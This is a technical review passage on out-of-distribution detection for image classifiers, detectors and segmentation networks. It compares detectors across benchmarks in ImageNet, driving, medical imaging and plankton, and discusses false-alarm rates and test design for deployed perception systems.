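*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* by Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) was an early study of large pretrained networks. Li and colleagues cite it among the work showing that size and pretraining reliably improve benchmark scores. Scores improve because a network that has seen more kinds of image learns more features that could distinguish a new class. In OpenOOD 1.5, DINOv2 improved both near and far detection, while CLIP clearly improved only far detection.

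Li and colleagues' measurements show slow improvement on ImageNet-OOD, whose new classes come from the same source as the training images. The table gives miss rates at 95% acceptance.

| Backbone | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| ViT-S/16 | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 71.0% |
| ViT-L/14, pretrained as CLIP | 68.6% | 68.5% |
| ViT-G/14, pretrained as DINOv2 | 56.2% | 44.8% |

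Even the largest network missed 45% of the new classes with the better of these two scores. The oracle was a linear classifier trained on the same features, with labelled examples of both groups. It did better but still had an error of over 5%. More scale will probably reduce both errors, but this evidence suggests the improvement will be slow.

A high AUROC after pretraining is hard to interpret if the pretraining images included the new classes. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD generally rose with accuracy on the known classes. Among the most accurate networks, however, AUROC was much higher for ViTs and ConvNeXts pretrained on ImageNet-21K, although accuracy hardly differed. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had probably been trained with the test classes as labels.

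Earlier exposure can also make detection worse. The leaked memos in Balachandran's benchmark looked familiar because they were among the documents used to fit the detector. With ImageNet-21K, the network learned separate features for the extra classes, but the detector's familiar images did not include those classes, so they could look novel.

Exposure doesn't explain all of the benefit, since Bitterwolf and colleagues found that ImageNet-21K pretraining also helped with NINCO classes that ImageNet-21K lacks. Pretraining on many labelled classes seems to produce features useful for other classes too.

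The kind of pretraining also matters. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested four ViTs pretrained with CLIP and an EfficientNet trained with 300 million additional images. All five were among the study's most accurate ImageNet-1K classifiers, but they were surprisingly poor at detecting NINCO's new classes. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K often gained less accuracy but detected the new classes better. So a team that chooses its backbone by accuracy alone could end up with a worse detector.

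### Distances measured within a class

The Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction of the feature space, so irrelevant directions can hide a small but important difference. Ren, Fort and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021). It subtracts a second distance, measured from the mean μ₀ of all training images with their overall covariance S₀:

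novelty = minᵢ (h − μᵢ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μᵢ) − (h − μ₀)ᵀ S₀⁻¹ (h − μ₀)

If all the known classes have the same mean along a direction, and that direction is uncorrelated with the other directions, then the spread within a class equals the overall spread along it. Both distances therefore contain the same term, which cancels. The remaining terms come from directions that distinguish the known classes.

This removes a lot of noise, but it can also remove the signal. If fur seals differ from sea lions only in a direction that doesn't vary between known classes, the relative distance doesn't capture the difference. It can also miss a far-OOD image that is unusual only in such directions.

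In Shin and Kim's tests on ResNet-50, making the plain Mahalanobis distance relative raised its near score from 55.4% to 76.7% and its far score from 74.1% to 86.2%. Mahalanobis++ already reduces some of the noise by scaling feature vectors to length one. Making it relative raised its near score by only one point and lowered its far score from 95.1% to 85.2%. On the two transformers, the far score fell by about one point or less.

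The relative distance is a good default when a team can't test many detectors on its own backbone. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that only the relative distance and scores based on the angle between feature vectors improved fairly consistently on MSP across networks. The relative distance's main weakness was on simple synthetic images such as blank frames.

Shin and Kim also developed PLUS, a signal designed to be added to an existing detector. It measures whether an image is unusual for its predicted class, using only the directions most typical of that class:

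1. Scale the training images' feature vectors to length one, and train a sparse autoencoder on them. This small network learns a dictionary of 6,144 directions and reconstructs each feature vector from at most 32 of them.
2. For each class, find the 16 directions that are most active on average in its training images, and keep this set fixed. Two images of the same class usually activate quite different directions, so without a fixed set their positions would not be comparable.
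3. Convert the 16 directions into perpendicular axes. Record the mean μ and covariance Σ of the class's training images along these axes.
4. For a new image, take the class that the classifier predicts and find the image's position v along that class's axes. The signal is z = (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ).
5. Put z and the existing detector's score on the same scale, using correctly classified familiar images, and add half of z to the score.

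Step 3 gives each class its own covariance matrix, whereas the Mahalanobis distance uses one for all classes. This is possible because the measurement is limited to 16 directions. A covariance matrix for 16 directions has 136 distinct entries, few enough to estimate from a few hundred images. A matrix for all 2,048 of ResNet-50's features would have about 2.1 million.

PLUS improved the near-OOD AUROC in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven backbones. The table shows five of them. GEN is a score based on how widely the classifier spreads its probability. The last column is the share of familiar images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of near-OOD images.

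| Backbone and detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | False-alarm rate, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, MSP | 76.0% → 79.3% | 85.2% → 89.6% | 65.7% → 63.4% |
| ResNet-50, ASH | 78.2% → 81.3% | 95.7% → 95.6% | 63.3% → 61.3% |
| ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis++ | 79.9% → 81.1% | 93.3% → 92.3% | 65.6% → 63.9% |
| ViT-B/16, GradNorm | 39.3% → 59.4% | 41.8% → 65.0% | 94.7% → 92.5% |
| Swin-T, GEN | 79.0% → 81.6% | 91.0% → 91.8% | 63.6% → 60.8% |

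The gains are impressively consistent, but the detectors still aren't good. The ones that improved most had been close to chance or below it, and the better ones' near-OOD score stayed at about 81%. A system using MSP or ASH would still have to flag more than 60% of familiar images to catch 95% of near-OOD ones.

Training the autoencoder took under ten minutes on one graphics card, and computing z adds at most 0.2% to the time the backbone takes per image. Far-OOD scores improved in 321 of 378 comparisons and never fell by more than about 1.8 points. Most of the drops were on Textures, whose images often have ordinary positions along the predicted class's axes.

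Shin and Kim also checked which parts of the method matter. On ResNet-50, Mahalanobis++ had a near score of 74.7% alone and 78.2% with PLUS. The combined score fell to 74.5% with 16 random directions and to 74.8% with one covariance shared by all classes, so both the choice of directions and the separate covariances are necessary. The autoencoder may not be, because ordinary principal components computed for each class did slightly better on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, though worse on ResNet-50.

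PLUS can't recover information that the features lack. Dai and colleagues look for more evidence elsewhere in the image by splitting its features into several parts, classifying each part, and checking whether that combination of classes occurred in training. A penguin might produce the labels "auk" and "camel", a combination that no training image had. Average AUROC was higher than with the best competing method, by 2.1 points on a ViT and 0.7 points on DINOv2. The method requires an extra model to split the features, and near-OOD images produced familiar combinations more often than far-OOD images did.

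### Naming the object instead

A vision-language model lets users change the list of classes without retraining. CLIP converts pictures and phrases into feature vectors, and training on captioned images gives matching pairs similar vectors. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "This is a dog", and picking the closest. *NegRefine* (2025) defines zero-shot OOD detection as deciding whether a picture belongs to any of the listed classes, using only CLIP and the class names.

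The basic detector built on a vision-language model scores an image by how well the best-matching class name fits it. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that this detector did worse on NINCO than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Later methods add names from outside the known classes and flag an image if these fit it better than the known names. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 95.0% for such a method with ImageNet-1K as the known classes.

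All four test sets behind that average are conventional far-OOD sets. One is Places, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 59.5% of the images they checked from its commonly used version. A detector that scored the images containing known objects like ordinary ID images could reach at most about 70% on that version, but the new method scored 93%. The method is probably good at telling pictures of scenes from pictures of objects, which is different from noticing that a scene contains no known object.

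Near-OOD detection needs names of things that look like the known classes, and one method, EOE, gets them by prompting a language model. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes two versions of the prompt, one for names closely related to the known classes and another for unrelated kinds of picture. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) also uses different procedures for near and far tests. Someone deploying a detector wouldn't know which version to use, although they could presumably use both lists at once.

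Large multimodal models, which answer questions about images in words, can process the list and the image together. *Reflexive Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Hwang, 2024) gave such models the 200 class names of ImageNet-200 and an extra option, "none of these classes". The models output a confidence for every option, and the score was the highest confidence in a known class. The table shows AUROC on a quarter of the benchmark's images, except for the last row, which shows the result for a ResNet-18 tested on the whole benchmark.

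| Model | NINCO | SSB-hard | Far-OOD average | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.1% | 81.4% | 96.9% | 85% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.0% | 77.4% | 96.6% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.2% | 58.1% | 93.0% | 80% |
| InternVL2-76B | 72.3% | 62.4% | 92.4% | 97% |
| OpenCLIP | 85.3% | 78.4% | 90.9% | 100% |
| ResNet-18, AugMix and ASH | 85.7% | 80.0% | 94.7% | not applicable |

GPT-4o did clearly better than the small specialised network on NINCO and slightly better on SSB-hard, but every model in the table still did worse on both near sets than on the far sets. The scores exclude answers that didn't follow the required format, including 15% of GPT-4o's, so they may not reflect its performance on all the images. These models date from 2024. Current ones are much better at recognising images, so the table probably understates what they can do.

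Kim and colleagues also had each model generate extra names for the picture, some similar to what it shows and some unrelated, and added them to the list. This brought the open-source models roughly level with the proprietary ones. GPT-4o also improved, especially on the near sets. The method has an advantage over a fixed list of extra names because the generated names depend on the picture.

A separate novelty score may be unnecessary if a model can name the object correctly. A system could let the model name anything it recognises, then check whether that name is on the list of in-distribution classes. This would work well for NINCO's fur seals. A ViT trained on ImageNet-21K's classes named most of them correctly, while the best detector missed nearly all of them. Naming works only if the right name is available and the model has learned what it refers to.

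*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) tested six vision-language models on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Each model classified every image twice, first with all 1,000 class names to choose from and then with the correct name removed, so that every answer in the second run was wrong. Many of the second-run tests are near-OOD, since the list for a picture of one dog breed still contained over a hundred other breeds.

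A good confidence score would be high for the correct answers from the first run and low for the answers from the second. The AUROC for telling them apart was 79.7% for CLIP with its softmax score and 85.4% for the best combination of model and score, which used LanguageBind. With the threshold set to keep 95% of the correct answers, only 46% of CLIP's accepted answers were right, and 58% of LanguageBind's. These percentages depend on how many test images lacked the right name, and they imply that CLIP accepted about 69% of those images and LanguageBind about 53%.

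A stricter threshold didn't solve the problem for Miller and colleagues, because making 95% of the accepted answers correct would have meant discarding 97% of CLIP's correct answers and 89% of LanguageBind's.

They found that adding more and more names to the list made both classification and the rejection of unknown objects worse. Each new name is another one the model can choose wrongly. With "fur seal" on the list, the model may call some sea lions fur seals, and a system that checks names would then flag a familiar animal as new. Closely related names are the most useful for near-OOD detection but also the most likely to cause such errors.

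Even a complete list of names helps only if the model can match them to the images. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) notes that the usual tests contain common objects that CLIP has probably seen in training, and recommends testing on specialised images such as pathology slides and satellite photographs. *ICONIC-444* (2026) provides such a test using industrial images. On its almond task, three CLIP-based detectors generally did worse than specialised detectors, and CLIP also classified the known classes poorly.

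## What a deployed perception system is likely to meet

A camera on a car will record rickshaws, loose dogs, fallen branches, wet roads and dirt on its own lens, but hardly ever a handwritten digit or a close-up of woven fabric. Many of the things it records are near-OOD or covariate shift, the kinds of unfamiliarity that detectors tend to handle worst. This expectation is plausible, but there is little data on how often each kind occurs.

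### Unusual objects in driving footage

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *CODA*, catalogued road objects that block a car's path, or are about to, and that a detector is likely to find difficult. (The lead author is not the Li of the oracle experiment.) An object qualified if it belonged to none of the common classes, such as pedestrian, cyclist, car and truck, or if it was an odd example of one. The largest source was ONCE, a collection of a million scenes from Chinese cities, which the team searched in four steps:

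1. They grouped the points from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams, into separate objects. This step needs no list of classes.
2. They used a segmentation network to discard background such as buildings and vegetation.
3. They discarded every object that a camera-based detector recognised as a common class.
4. They checked the remaining scenes, about a tenth of the total, by eye.

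This left 1,057 scenes, or 0.1% of the million. With scenes from two other collections, the catalogue has 5,937 objects in 34 classes. Most are traffic cones and barriers, and the rarer classes include dogs and strollers. A cone counts as novel here only because the list of common classes omits it, and a developer could fix that by adding a label.

The 0.1% is weak evidence about how often unknowns occur. It comes from one set of recordings, mostly from well-regulated urban areas, where the team expected few unusual objects. The third step also removes unknown objects that look like known ones. If the camera-based detector mistook a horse-drawn carriage for a truck, this step removed the carriage before anyone saw it. The catalogue therefore probably undercounts near-OOD objects in particular, and we can't use it to estimate what share of road novelties are near-OOD.

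The selected scenes are even less informative about weather and lighting. Of the scenes, 4% are rainy and 9% are at night, but these are shares of scenes with unusual objects, not of all driving. Changed conditions probably still account for many more unfamiliar frames than new objects do, because rain affects every frame while it lasts, whereas a dog may cross the road in a few seconds.

Standard object detectors did badly on the catalogue. Li, Chen and colleagues measured average recall, the share of objects found, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how closely the predicted box fits the object. The best detector scored 12.8%, compared with 40.4% on the driving dataset it was trained on. Even with the loosest requirement, it found 23% of the objects. An "open-world" detector, which can label an object as unknown, had an average recall of 3.4% on the novel classes.

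### Overlooked or mistaken for something known

An image classifier labels every picture, so the danger with a new object is a wrong label. An object detector must first draw a box around the object, and can then flag the box as unknown or give it a known label. But it may also draw no box, and then a novelty score computed for each box can't flag the object.

Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) counted these outcomes separately in *FindMeIfYouCan*. They took detectors trained on the 20 classes of Pascal VOC, an older collection of everyday photographs, and tested them on new objects from two larger collections, COCO and Open Images. Near objects include zebras (close to horses), foxes (close to dogs) and laptops (close to televisions). A third group, called "farther", pairs detectors trained on BDD100K, a driving dataset, with general photographs. The team checked the images by hand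 and removed those that showed known classes.

The table shows what happened to the new objects with Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, and the GEN score. "Overlooked" is the remainder after subtracting the other two outcomes.

| New objects | Flagged as unknown | Taken for a known class | Overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, near | 26% | 14% | 60% |
| COCO, far | 11% | 9% | 80% |
| Open Images, near | 17% | 16% | 67% |
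| Open Images, far | 7% | 5% | 88% |
| COCO, farther | 3% | 2% | 95% |
| Open Images, farther | 3% | 1% | 96% |

The detector misses most new objects in every group, but it misses fewer of those close to the training data. Montoya and colleagues suggest that these may be easier to find because the detector has to locate objects. A zebra presumably looks enough like a horse for the detector to draw a box around it.

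Near objects are also mistaken for known classes more often, but mainly because the detector locates more of them. Among the COCO objects that got a box, GEN classified 35% of the near ones and 44% of the far ones as known. For Open Images, the figures were 48% and 44%. MSP classified 75% to 82% as known in all four groups. Unlike in image classification, resemblance to a known class makes little consistent difference to whether the novelty score flags an object once this detector has found it.

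AUROC doesn't reflect most of this because it is calculated only from the boxes that the detector draws. With GEN, it was 87.4% for near and 84.5% for far objects from COCO, even though the detector overlooked 60% of one group and 80% of the other. In the benchmark that *FindMeIfYouCan* revises, Faster R-CNN trained on driving scenes drew no box in 59% of the Open Images pictures, so published scores for that test came from the other 41%.

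The "farther" results are harder to interpret, since the training data changed along with the distance. They also depend on the detector. RT-DETR, a newer transformer-based model, flagged 25% of the "farther" COCO objects when combined with the Mahalanobis distance. Only a third of the boxes it flagged there matched a labelled new object, although some of the rest may contain real but unlabelled objects.

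### Strange vehicles and strange road surfaces

Segmentation networks label every pixel, so they have no separate detection step that could miss an object. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) tested novelty scores on networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with 19 evaluation classes. One of their datasets has 100 web images with objects outside those classes, such as animals and unusual vehicles. The other has 327 images of obstacles on the road, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps.

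The table lists pixel-level average precision, then the share of normal pixels flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar pixels. Random guessing would give an average precision of about 14% on the first dataset and 0.3% on the second.

| Method | Unfamiliar objects | Road obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 28.0% / 72.0% | 15.7% / 16.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 20.0% / 87.0% | 20.9% / 13.1% |
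| Image resynthesis | 52.3% / 25.9% | 37.2% / 4.7% |
| Maximised entropy | 85.5% / 15.0% | 85.1% / 0.8% |

Image resynthesis redraws the scene from the predicted labels and checks where the drawing differs from the photograph. Maximised entropy trains the network to give uncertain predictions on extra images of unfamiliar objects, much like outlier exposure. It does far better than the scores borrowed from image classification, but it still missed 136 of the 388 obstacles at the loosest overlap requirement and raised 151 false detections.

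The methods designed for this task did worse on vehicles, such as rickshaws, carriages and jet skis, than on other objects. Cityscapes contains several kinds of vehicle, so resemblance to known classes probably explains part of the difference. If so, this is the near-OOD gap in a setting closer to real driving than ImageNet.

Unfamiliar roads caused the opposite error, false alarms. Chan and colleagues found that cracks and leaves can trigger them, and that a wet or gravel surface may look like an anomaly. One method, which estimates how common a pixel's features are in Cityscapes, produced 11,037 false detections on the 327 obstacle images, or about 34 per image. On LostAndFound, an obstacle dataset filmed with the same set-up as Cityscapes, it produced about two per image. The team excluded another 85 images, taken at night and in extreme weather, from their experiments because the conditions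 differed too much, so the published results cover easier conditions than those a car drives in.

### Tissue samples, surgery and plankton

In medicine, the system often knows what kind of picture to expect, and the likely novelty is a different disease, instrument or scanner. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, tested 24 post-hoc detectors on three tasks:

- **Tumour tissue.** The classifier separates dividing cells from look-alikes and other tissue. Near images come from other tumour types, in humans and dogs, and far images show cervical and breast cells prepared with different stains.
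- **Surgery.** The classifier names the instrument in a gallbladder operation or reports that there is none. Near images show different instruments in other abdominal operations and in gallbladder surgery, and far images show bowel polyps and eye surgery.
- **Brain scans.** The classifier separates Alzheimer's patients from healthy people using MRI. Near images show strokes, tumours and CT scans, and far images show hearts and abdomens.

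The table shows AUROC for near and far images.

| Detector | Tumour tissue | Surgery | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.9% / 80.9% | 50.2% / 32.5% | 53.5% / 78.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.6% / 90.2% | 55.4% / 37.8% | 97.7% / 100% |
| ViM | 62.7% / 84.8% | 81.1% / 55.3% | 98.4% / 100% |
| Multi-layer Mahalanobis | 91.8% / 100% | 97.1% / 98.5% | 99.5% / 100% |

The gap is more than 20 points for the first three detectors on tumour tissue, but it is reversed for the same three in surgery. The reversal occurs partly because the classifier gave the label "no instrument" to the polyp images with more confidence than to familiar images. If a polyp picture contains no instrument, that label is correct, even though the picture comes from the wrong part of the body. Whether accepting the picture is an error therefore depends on what the label is used for.

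One of the near sets contains robotic instruments from pig kidney operations. When the classifier mislabeled these instruments as "grasper", its average confidence was 94%, compared with 79% when it predicted "grasper" for familiar images. The instruments' features clustered near the grasper class, so confidence-based scores rated them as more familiar than real graspers. The average AUROC of these scores on this set was 34%.

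The success of the multi-layer Mahalanobis distance, with layer weights fitted partly on OOD images, depends on what else changes along with the class. It separated one group of tumours almost perfectly from the familiar ones, but that group also came from a different species, scanner and institution. Its performance dropped sharply on another group, which came from the same species, scanner and institution as the familiar tumours and differed mainly in cell type. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that much of the method's strength comes from detecting covariate shift.

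That can be useful in a hospital, where a new scanner may make the classifier unreliable. It doesn't help with a new disease imaged with the usual scanner. The useful layers also vary with the task. When Krumpl and colleagues fitted such weights, early layers got the most weight for tumour tissue, middle layers for surgery and late layers for ImageNet.

Mild changes can also be hard to detect. Smoke from cauterised tissue often drifts across the camera's view during surgery. MSP had an AUROC of 32% for telling smoky images from clear ones, so when a smoky image was paired with a clear one, it scored the smoky image as more familiar about two-thirds of the time.

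Results for plankton monitoring are more encouraging. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, Han, He and colleagues (2025) used images from Daya Bay in southern China, where jellyfish can clog a power plant's cooling system. They trained classifiers on 54 kinds of plankton and tested them on 26 related kinds, 12 kinds of clutter such as bubbles and body fragments, and seven general datasets, including digits and scenes. The table gives AUROC, followed by the miss rate at 95% acceptance.

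| Detector | Related plankton | Bubbles and particles | General datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.4% / 35% | 93.5% / 37% | 87.6% / 47% |
| Energy | 94.7% / 24% | 87.5% / 57% | 94.1% / 36% |
| Mahalanobis | 93.4% / 45% | 96.7% / 21% | 100% / 0% |
| ViM | 96.3% / 23% | 97.6% / 14% | 100% / 0% |

The Mahalanobis distance and ViM do worse as the new images get closer to the training data, as they do on ImageNet, but MSP does best on related plankton and worst on the general datasets. All the near scores in the table are much higher than those on ImageNet. This may be because learning 54 similar-looking classes forces a network to represent small differences in shape, which also helps it detect a new species. The scores are somewhat inflated, because Han and colleagues report each detector with whichever of up to nine backbones scored best on the test images.

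Unknowns are also common here, unlike on the road. Han and colleagues write that noise images make up the vast majority in practice. If 900 of every 1,000 images showed bubbles or particles, ViM at this threshold would accept 95 of the 100 plankton images and 124 of the other 900. More than half of the accepted images would then show bubbles or particles, despite ViM's AUROC of 97.6%.

### A hundred novel frames in a million

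On the road, familiar frames far outnumber new ones. Suppose a camera records a million frames, 100 of which show something new, and the detector's threshold accepts 95% of familiar frames. The detector then raises about 50,000 false alarms, whatever the new objects are.

The number of the 100 novelties that the detector catches depends on how close they are to the training data. If far novelties lie three standard deviations from the familiar mean in the toy model with normally distributed scores, and near novelties lie one, the AUROCs are 98% and 76%. The lower figure matches MSP's near-OOD average on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. The detector catches about 91 of the 100 if all are far and 26 if all are near. With half of each, as in a benchmark that weights the two groups equally, it catches 59. If 90% are near, it catches about 32.

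A stricter limit on false alarms makes this worse, and hurts near detection most:

| False alarms per million frames | Caught if all far | Caught if 90% near | Caught if all near |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 91 | 32 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 75 | 16 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 46 | 6 | 2 |

At 30 frames per second, a million frames is a little over nine hours of driving. The top row works out to three false alarms every two seconds, and even the bottom row to nearly two a minute. No driver or remote operator could respond to alarms at the top row's rate, and a car that braked for each one would be dangerous.

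Novel frames may be more common than this. At CODA's rate of 0.1%, a million frames would include 1,000 novel ones. If 90% of those were near, the detector in the top row would still raise about 150 false alarms for every novel frame it caught. The 90% is an assumption, since nobody has measured the share. Still, a benchmark average can't serve as a catch rate in the field, because it depends on the mix of objects that the benchmark's designers chose. A different mix of equally real objects can nearly halve it.

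### Why a quiet detector proves little

The lack of an alarm is some evidence that a frame is familiar, but its strength depends on how far any novelty would be from the training data. Suppose a frame has a 1% chance of showing something new. If any novelty would be far, the lack of an alarm lowers that chance to 0.09%. If it would be near, the chance falls only to 0.78%. The best detector accepted 98% of NINCO's fur seals at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, so the lack of an alarm would make a fur seal slightly more likely.

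The total number of alarms is no better a warning. In the mix with 90% near novelties, the 100 novel frames add about 27 alarms to the 50,000 expected without them. Random variation would typically change that total by more than 200, even if the frames were independent. A fleet could therefore encounter a new kind of vehicle repeatedly without a visible change in its alarm statistics.

Even an object that looks strange to people may not trigger an alarm. Li and colleagues' car-and-truck classifier, for example, confidently labelled dogs as trucks.

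### Testing the confusions that do harm

Since no test set can contain every unknown, it makes sense to start from the consequences of a mistake. Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark cannot certify a system as fit for real-world use, and that their datasets are far too small to represent every type of anomaly. A more specific test can at least measure the errors that a particular system can't afford. The evidence above suggests building one roughly as follows:

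1. List what the system does in response to each known label. A car may predict that a "truck" will keep to its lane, for instance.
2. For each label, look for new objects that could plausibly receive it but require a different response. A horse-drawn carriage labelled as a truck may stop or turn in ways that no truck would.
3. Photograph these objects with the same cameras as the familiar ones. Otherwise a detector may succeed by recognising the camera, as the multi-layer distance partly did with tumour tissue.
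4. Add familiar objects in rain, on gravel and in poor light, and count an alarm as false if the system still handles them correctly.
5. Report each class separately, and distinguish objects that the system overlooked from those it mislabelled.

The last distinction matters because a better novelty score might help when a detector labels a camel as a horse, but it won't help when the detector draws no box around the camel.

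Such tests don't have to be enormous. If a detector catches all of 59 independent examples of a class, its miss rate on that class is below 5% with 95% confidence. Waiting for 59 horse-drawn carriages to appear in ordinary footage could take a very long time, so a team would have to go and look for them. They would need to find different carriages, because repeated frames of the same one are not independent examples.

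### Where the gap matters less

Deployed systems do meet inputs that are far from their training data. Bubbles are a daily nuisance in plankton monitoring, and a camera can fail or a lens can be covered. Detecting such inputs is therefore useful, but some strong detectors have accepted all-black and all-white frames.

Some near misses are also harmless, as when a car brakes for a cat it has mistaken for a dog. Chan and colleagues created their obstacle test partly because the boundary between classes such as cars and vans is fuzzy. The test measures only whether a method detects something in the way. When catching 95% of the relevant pixels, the best method flagged 0.8% of the normal ones on this test, compared with 15% on the test for unfamiliar objects. The two datasets differ in many ways, but a system that only needs to avoid objects can sometimes do so without determining whether they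 are new.

Tracking an object over several frames could help too. If the errors in each frame were independent, averaging the scores of nine frames would increase the separation from one standard deviation to three, and the catch rate for near novelties would rise from 26% to 91%. But successive frames are nearly identical, and if their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the catch rate could not exceed about 41%, however many frames the system averaged. If the network represents the new object as a known one from every angle, tracking will only increase the system's confidence in the wrong label.

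Adding another type of sensor is more promising because it can fail in different ways. Li, Chen and colleagues tested their search procedure, which combines lidar with camera images, on 309 scenes that they had selected without using the procedure. When loosely fitting bounding boxes counted as detections, it found 64% of the large unusual objects and 40% of the medium-sized ones. Faster R-CNN, using the camera alone, found 29% and 26%. Lidar registers that something solid is on the road even if the network has never seen anything like it. However, lidar doesn't identify the object, and the procedure still discards anything that its camera-based detector mistakes for a common class.
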